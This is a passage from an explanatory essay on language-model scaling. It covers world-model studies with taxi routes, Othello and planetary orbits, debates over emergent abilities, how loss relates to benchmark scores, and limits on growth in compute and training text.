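Each detour in the table forced the network to take the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%.

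Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

A network can have a low loss and a poor map because the loss measures only its performance on sequences like those in training. If the training routes are all shortest routes, none of them includes recovering from a wrong turn, so failing to learn how to recover doesn't raise the network's loss.

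The results for Othello also depended on the training data. The network trained on 20 million random games passed the compression and distinction tests and still worked when moves were forced. The one trained on about 110,000 human tournament games failed the tests and stopped working as soon as a move was forced. Random games reach far more of the possible positions than tournament games do, although the play is poor.

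### Finding the map after all

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. From the same activations, a simple probe could also identify which intersection each turn leads to, with 89% accuracy for intersections left out of the probe's training.

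The network used this map to navigate. In one test, the taxi was one turn from its destination, and Beckmann and colleagues changed its recorded position to another intersection that was also one turn away, but in a different direction. The network then chose the turn that was correct from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never without an edit. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

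The network produced such a strange map because the test routes were much longer than those in training, with destinations typically 32 turns away instead of 9. On long routes, the signal for the current intersection weakened. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions (the superposition described in the previous section), so when the signal was weak, another intersection could interfere, and the network made a turn that would have been legal somewhere else.

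Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuation made the ride longer and harder.

If the network failed because it lost track of its position, strengthening the right signal should help. Doing so raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so an accurate map isn't enough if the network can't reliably track its position.

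The rebuttal also applies only to training on random walks. In the network trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, so the original criticism of that network largely holds.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of distance, and the same law applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the law behind them.

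"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a Transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The paper then applies an "inductive bias probe", which tests the assumptions a network relies on when it has too little data to settle a question. This involved training copies of the network further on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the copies should have given similar answers for planets in similar states. They often didn't, and they often gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

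The researchers also trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure found Newton's law when they replaced the network with a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

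In a similar test on Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Networks trained further to draw the board often drew it wrongly, but the board they drew allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The earlier training still taught the Transformer something useful about the board, because it could then learn to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a Transformer trained from scratch.

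Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. To an untrained network, neighbouring bins are no more related than distant ones. After training, the network had learned their order only approximately, with an R² of 0.86. It's hard to learn a law about distance without learning which positions are close together.

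Liu and colleagues then fed coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, it encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

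The network with the longer context was more Keplerian, and it made better predictions because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. It still learned real structure, since the orbits are ellipses. But a lower loss needn't lead a network to the deeper explanation when a shallower one predicts the training data just as well. The two explanations would make different predictions in a situation the data never included, such as another star passing close by.

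Vafa's test may also have failed to measure what the original network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and applied only a linear probe. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. When they trained the whole network further to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was only 0.05. The extra training had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance.

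Internò and colleagues blamed the narrow data used for this extra training, in which every star had the same mass. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues had also used thousands of solar systems with stars of different masses and still found no consistent law. The formula recovered from the unchanged network was only approximate, with an inverse-square term and some leftover terms. The network probably contained useful information about force, but nothing as clean as Newton's law. Neither study edited that information to see whether the orbit predictions depended on it.

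### Do large models agree with one another?

When a model is trained on ordinary text or photographs, researchers have no known structure to check it against, so one alternative is to compare models with each other. If different networks learn the same structure, their internal representations should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is happening, even between models of images and models of text, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the reasoning, pictures and words are both projections of the same underlying reality.

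Researchers often measure agreement between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. They show both models the same items, such as pictures and their captions, and find which items each model places closest together. If both place a picture of a cat near a picture of a tiger, they agree about that pair.

However, larger models' representations can look more similar just by chance. Gröger and colleagues argued this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and corrected for it by shuffling which items went together and measuring how much similarity remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, the trend toward greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare whole sets of representations, but survived for measures that compare nearest neighbours. This means that larger models are increasingly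 similar in which items they represent as most alike, but not in how far apart they place them.

This is evidence of convergence, though of a weaker kind than the original claim suggested. It doesn't show that the models are right, since models that agree could have picked up the same shallow regularities or mistakes from similar data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It argues that supporting a stronger claim would require looking at how models use their representations in tasks.

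In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raised a different worry, that networks can produce the right output with disorganised internal representations. They compared small networks that drew the same picture. Some came from a website where people had bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished image. A single parameter in the bred networks often controlled a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth opened, while changing a parameter in the trained networks tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture. They call the disorganised kind a fractured, entangled representation and suspect that large models have the same problem, but this remains a conjecture because the networks they compared were tiny and learned one picture each.

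Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked more directly inside language models and found that they did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One part of a network might favour answers between 150 and 180, for example, while another favours answers that end in 8. Combined with other heuristics, these can pick out 158 without following the method taught in school. This falls between the two possibilities Branwen described, memorising sums and learning to add. The heuristics work for many pairs of numbers the model has never seen together, but they may not work for much longer numbers.

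Other researchers found a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules, in Othello-GPT, the same network whose board state can be read and edited. The two findings are compatible, since these heuristics could together keep an accurate record of the board. A network can therefore track the state of its world very well without containing anything like a short statement of that world's rules.

Language models can also solve a problem yet treat equivalent descriptions of it differently. In the taxi-route study, Vafa and colleagues also gave models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every one. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often allowed different further clues after each, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is little evidence about current models.

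### Do more data and larger models help?

In the taxi experiments, the kind of data mattered more than the size of the network. The table gives some of Beckmann's comparisons. Besides predicting the next turn, the last network in the table was trained to predict its own next internal state, an objective that *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced.

| Training routes | Layers and width of network | Intersections identified reliably | Rides that stay on real streets | Success with detours |
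|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, extra objective | 48 × 384 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The network trained on noisy shortest paths was much larger and had 14 times as many training tokens as the one trained on shortest paths, but its results were hardly better. The random walks contained nearly three times as many tokens as the noisy shortest paths, so dataset size may explain some of the difference in results, but the most obvious difference is that random walks go to places an efficient driver would avoid. Among the networks trained on random walks, the narrower one navigated better, although it had only about a seventeenth as many parameters. Its map was no more accurate,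 but it made fewer errors in tracking its position.

More data did help with the orbit tokens. In a simplified version of the problem, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the network's map of space shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The error grew with the number of bins, so finer tokens needed more data. Widening the token representations beyond about eight dimensions brought no further improvement. With 7,000 bins, the gains from data slowed markedly as the training set approached 100 million tokens.

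*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested whether networks could infer unseen transitions between states that followed from a constraint on the transitions they had seen. Networks trained to predict the next state learned every transition in their training data but got at most 0.4% of the others right, no better than guessing. Making the network 17 times larger, the world 8 times larger or the training 20 times longer made no difference. A different training method, which taught the network to combine steps, raised the score to 97% with the same world, training paths and network. The result shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly and gain nothing from further scaling of the same kind. It doesn't rule out improvement at the scale of a modern language model, because the largest of these networks had only about 10 million parameters.

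The taxi network did learn deeper structure with longer training. Beckmann and colleagues tracked one of the narrower random-walk networks during training and found that it learned which turns were legal, and the rough direction of the destination, before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. At first it grouped together intersections that allowed the same turns, much as the Othello networks grouped boards. As it then learned to separate the intersections within each group, it got better at handling long rides and detours.

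## Does lower loss bring new abilities?

Researchers could check the taxi network's map against the real streets of Manhattan, but they have no complete list of what a large language model ought to know, so they compare its loss with its scores on tests. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But researchers can forecast a model's general strength without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

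### Sudden gains and strict marking

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the examples included logical argument and understanding figures of speech. On some tests, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. This makes forecasting difficult, because researchers can't tell from experiments with small models what a large one will do.

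Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on these tokens (nats per token) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
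|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Suppose a test marks a ten-token answer correct only if every token is right, and a model's errors are independent. Raising the model's per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% removes an average of one wrong token per answer, as does raising it from 80% to 90%. But the first improvement raises the test score by about half a percentage point, and the second raises it by about 24 points. On a test with 100 questions, the model at 50% would usually score zero, so it would seem unable to do the task.

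Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in the arithmetic of GPT models. The sudden improvement disappeared when they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer. They also produced apparent emergence in image models just by choosing a suitable metric.

So a test score can jump without a jump inside the network. The jump can still matter to users, since a phone number with one wrong digit is no more useful than one with five. Giving partial credit also doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some improvements stayed "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric.

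### Loss thresholds

Model size is a poor guide to ability, because a small model with a lot of training can predict text as well as a larger one with less. Several studies have found that two such models also tend to get similar test scores. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain threshold (as summarised in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

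The claim that an ability has a loss threshold is stronger than the claim behind the table. In the ten-token example, each reduction of 0.1 nats per token in the loss multiplies the chance of a perfect answer by about 2.7, even when that chance is too small for a test to detect. If there were a real threshold, lowering the loss would not improve the model's performance on the task at all until the loss reached the threshold.

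A new ability could appear suddenly as loss falls if a task requires several skills at once. To solve a maths problem written in words, a model has to work out what the question asks, choose a method and do the arithmetic. Learning any one of these skills lowers the loss on other text, but the model may keep failing the problem until it has learned all of them. This fits the theory that models learn in discrete pieces, but it is hard to distinguish from very gradual improvement that a test is too short or too strict to show.

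### How closely do test scores follow loss?

Some researchers have found a very simple relationship. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues even put it in the title of their paper, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Others have found that scores follow the loss more closely after a transformation such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. The ten-token example has exactly this form, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = −10.

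Lourie and colleagues checked how often such a formula works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

Lower loss may still help on the other 61%. Tasks on which models suddenly improved also count as irregular, and some trends probably didn't show because the models were too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in a group of models with a wide range of losses but not in a group with a narrower range. The details of a test also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which gave the models a different number of answers to choose from.

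A more basic problem is that the relationship between loss and test scores can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. They used HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured the loss on C4, the scores of both sets of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 scored much better than those trained on RedPajama at the same loss. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

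A model can be good at predicting code and mediocre at predicting conversation, so a single loss figure can't fully describe it. Loss and ability are much more tightly related when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same training data and the same loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it. This is compatible with Lourie's warning a year earlier about unreliable predictions, which was largely about changes in the data or the test.

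### Why the wrong answers matter

Even with fixed data, a multiple-choice score is harder to predict than the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a 2024 study of five families of open models that this is because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2%, and the three wrong options 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The rest goes to text that isn't one of the options. Only the four options are compared, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% but one of the wrong options 5%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 3.2 nats instead of 3.9, but it gets the question wrong.

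To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, researchers have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability among the available options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy was even more weakly correlated with compute.

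Strict metrics may not fully explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly, which complicates the 2023 critique that blamed them. The Brier score, a more lenient metric, gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. It followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but much less closely than the log-probability of the correct answer, because it also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends by averaging over dozens of benchmarks, since an unexpectedly high score on one often offsets an unexpectedly low score on another.

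A group at Apple left the loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from training compute, C, with the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The ten-token example shows why this might work. There, −ln Q is ten times the loss per token, so if the loss on the answer falls as a power law towards zero, −ln Q does too.

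Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had extrapolated further in 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly, though performance on individual problems sometimes got worse before it got better.

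These are good forecasts, but they don't settle the dispute about emergence. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula, they left out every model that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such scores are noisy. So the formula can describe how an ability improves once scores are clearly above chance, but it hasn't been shown to predict when a model that scores at chance will start to succeed.

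### Different abilities at the same loss

The results so far are mostly about base models, but people use models that have also been post-trained. Ivanov provides the most direct estimate of how much post-training changes the results, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Ivanov then fitted a simple formula:

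index score = constant + a × base-model loss + b × release date

The coefficient a should be negative, since a lower loss is better. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in the scores. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best scores among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was about 52% of the overall trend, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

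Ivanov measured the loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection of text, all newer than the models' training data, and got much the same answer with each. This is reassuring, given how much the choice of text mattered in Lourie's comparison.

Better post-training is the obvious explanation for the gain at fixed loss, but the release date also reflects everything else that improved over those 18 months, including how long models reason before they answer. Some of the gain may also come from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. Newer models probably tend to have lower losses too, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much of the variation is explained by loss alone.

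OpenAI's models show a larger effect. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same base-model loss, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published, gives o1 a score of 142.5 at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than these three models but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had about the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. On Epoch AI's own index, o1 scores about 143 and o3 about 147, close to their scores on Anthropic's version.

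At 6.9 points a year, a gain of 22 points would take more than three years, yet OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. Part of the reason is that Ivanov included only reasoning models, so the comparison misses the gain from introducing reasoning training. Epoch AI found that the best index scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

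Conversely, OpenAI's losses have fallen much faster since early 2026, but METR, the evaluator behind the analysis by Cotra and Denain, found no matching acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. Lower loss may still be as useful as before, because a point on the index isn't a natural unit like a kilogram, and there is no reason to expect a given reduction in loss to always add the same number of points.

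### Why reasoning doesn't lower the loss

Models often give much better answers when they write out their working first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. But OpenAI states that this does not reduce a model's perplexity, a measure of its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Researchers measure the loss by scoring the base model on existing text, without letting it stop to write notes. Writing out its reasoning for a user later doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no effect on the measured loss.

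Suppose a held-out page contains "47 × 86 = 4,042". A base model that has to produce the product immediately might give it a probability of 5%, a loss of 3.0 nats for the whole answer. If the model writes out its working, it can calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two. If it has a 95% chance of getting each of these three steps right, it reaches the correct answer about 86% of the time. But the page contains no working, so the model's loss there is still 3.0 nats.

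Reinforcement learning can make the model use this method more often. Suppose the base model writes out its working on 10% of attempts and guesses on the rest, so it gets the product right about 13% of the time. If the developer rewards correct answers until the model shows its working on 99% of attempts, its success rate rises to about 85%, even though it is no better at the individual steps. This fits Pachocki's description of other training methods as "harnessing" the intelligence of the base model. In practice, reinforcement learning may also teach the model new methods or make each step more reliable. A loss measured before that training doesn't reflect any of these improvements.

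In principle, a model could reason before predicting each token of ordinary text. It would then be better at predicting the product of 47 and 86, and perhaps the name of the murderer in a detective story. The average loss would probably fall only slightly, because few tokens have an answer that anyone could work out. For example, reasoning can't reveal whether the woman in an earlier example ordered tea or coffee if the text contains no clue.

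A better base model can benefit more from reasoning, because a small gain in reliability at each step makes a long solution much more likely to be correct. Krajewski and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave models several attempts at each programming problem. Extra attempts reduced −ln Q, where Q is the share of problems solved, faster for models with more training compute.

This makes it harder to say that half of progress comes from pretraining and half from post-training. Ivanov's formula adds the two effects, so it assumes that a year of other improvements adds the same number of points to every base model. If better post-training helps strong base models more than weak ones, part of the gain depends on both, and no single percentage can split it between them.

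### Can anyone test the strong hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a version of the strong scaling hypothesis in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Following Schaeffer's 2023 critique, they count an ability as emergent only if it appears sharply and nobody could easily have predicted when. The unpredictability requirement makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. If a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can say that the next model will, and if someone correctly predicts when an ability will appear, it no longer counts as emergent.

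They also doubt that current tests measure the right things. We know a lot about how language develops in children, from single syllables to full sentences, so we can say what a child should be able to do at each stage. We have no comparable theory for AI, so it is hard to know whether a test measures a real cognitive ability or just success on that test.

The first objection is right about the claim that "something new will emerge", but researchers have since made narrower claims that could be proved wrong. The perplexity-capability correspondence would fail if two models with the same training data and the same loss had clearly different abilities. Krajewski's formula could have been far off for the larger models. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 already refutes the simplest claim, that a finished model with a lower base-model loss is always more capable. None of these tests covers the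 whole strong hypothesis, but they check the link between prediction and ability that it depends on.

The objection about measurement is weaker than it was in 2024, because AI now produces important new results in mathematics. Proving an open conjecture is valuable in itself, whether or not it is a good proxy for some other ability. But these results don't show that anyone could have predicted them from the loss. OpenAI's next forecast has the same weakness, because the company expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to overfeed.news, but doesn't name them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin propose naming the abilities and the tests in advance. For OpenAI, that would mean publishing a list of tasks that a model at 0.7 should be able to do, and that its current models can't, before training the model.

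## Can data and compute keep growing?

OpenAI's expectation of a loss near 0.7, like any forecast of better prediction, assumes that developers can keep enlarging their training runs. Compute has grown quickly so far because several trends multiply. The supply of human text grows far more slowly, and developers may use up most of it within a few years.

### How the gains compound

Developers spend more on training each year, each dollar buys more computing power, and better methods get more out of every operation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

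Researchers express the third trend as a saving. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute doubles a developer's "effective compute". Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, cite an estimate that such savings add a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, the three trends give

growth in effective compute ≈ 3.5 × 1.49 × 2.5 ≈ 13 times a year

These gains compound, so effective compute is 169 times its starting level after two years and about 2,200 times after three.

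In Chinchilla's original fit, reducible loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15. If effective compute grows thirteenfold each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by 13^(−0.15), or 0.68, so it falls by about a third annually. The table starts from a made-up reducible loss of 0.300 nats.

| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Improvement that year |
|---|---|---|---|
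| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | |
| 1 | 13 | 0.204 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 169 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 28,561 | 0.064 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 371,293 | 0.044 | 0.021 |

Each year removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the fifth year brings about a fifth of the first year's improvement. To remove another 0.096 nats in the second year, developers would need 68 times as much effective compute instead of 13 times. In the third year they would need about 1.8 million times as much, and by the fourth, less than 0.096 nats of reducible loss would remain.

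Steady exponential growth should produce a loss curve that flattens. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's curve has become steeper since early 2026, so steady growth can't fully explain it.

### How long can compute keep growing?

Spending is probably the hardest of the three trends to sustain. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to more than $500 billion in five years. If spending levelled off while chips and methods kept improving, effective compute would grow 3.7-fold a year, and reducible loss would fall by 18% a year instead of 32%. Halving that loss would take three and a half years instead of just under two.

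Chip supply is another limit. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, much less than the fivefold growth in training compute. Longer training runs explain part of the difference, having added a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027. Developers have economic reasons not to go further, since those who start later can use better chips and methods.

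The rest of the difference comes from the largest runs taking up a growing share of the world's chips. That share can still grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that five leading developers together probably used less than half. But in the long run, training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year and methods improved as before, reducible loss would fall by about 24% a year.

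### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues published an estimate of the world's public text in 2022 and later revised it with figures for 2024. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

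They then made two adjustments that largely cancel out. Removing duplicates and poor material would leave developers with only 10% to 40% of the text, but training on that text several times could give them the benefit of three to five times as much. The result was an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of known size in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, or a year earlier if they trained on much more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio calls for.

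Some leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets, so we can only guess how close they are to using the whole effective stock. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have processed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Using the whole stock at the same ratio would take about a hundred times as much compute, which developers would reach in roughly three years if compute grew fivefold each year.

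Private messages and closed social media might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half, and training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy. Hiring writers is impractical at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

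Developers with more compute may be able to use more of the web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the whole sample. These larger models also benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so filtering makes sense for now.

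### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to test how much models learn from repeated text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion tokens.

They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the last:

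effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. For a training set of 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives these values.

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent in fresh text (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16.0 |

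Even this overstates the value of heavy repetition. In some runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss started to rise again because the models were overfitting, which means they were memorising the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text.

How many times training data can safely be repeated varies. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that models could usefully train on a scarce dataset up to 15 or 20 times if it was mixed with plenty of other text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), training on Wikipedia text twice did little harm, but training on a smaller amount many times was much worse than training on fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner than ordinary ones, which matters because many of the newest models use that design.

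Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. With 200 million tokens, the usual training methods got the loss no lower than 3.75 nats, and adding parameters or epochs eventually raised it. Their first remedy was to use about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. Larger models then kept improving towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats.

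Their second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which helps because each model picks up somewhat different regularities. Combining both remedies lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, which the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The 5.17 figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, but a real group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was 3.75 times as data-efficient. A single small model trained partly on the output of such a group kept most of the benefit.

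Kim and colleagues report an even larger gain from further training on mathematical text. Eight models together, trained on 4 billion tokens, scored an average of 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But the eight models were also trained with smaller batches and repeated epochs, unlike the single model, so averaging the models accounts for only part of the gain.

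A developer can make these gains only once. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold improvement in data efficiency postpones the shortage by less than two years. Kim and colleagues expect the improvement to hold for larger training sets, but the largest they tested had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth the size of the big training sets of 2024.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

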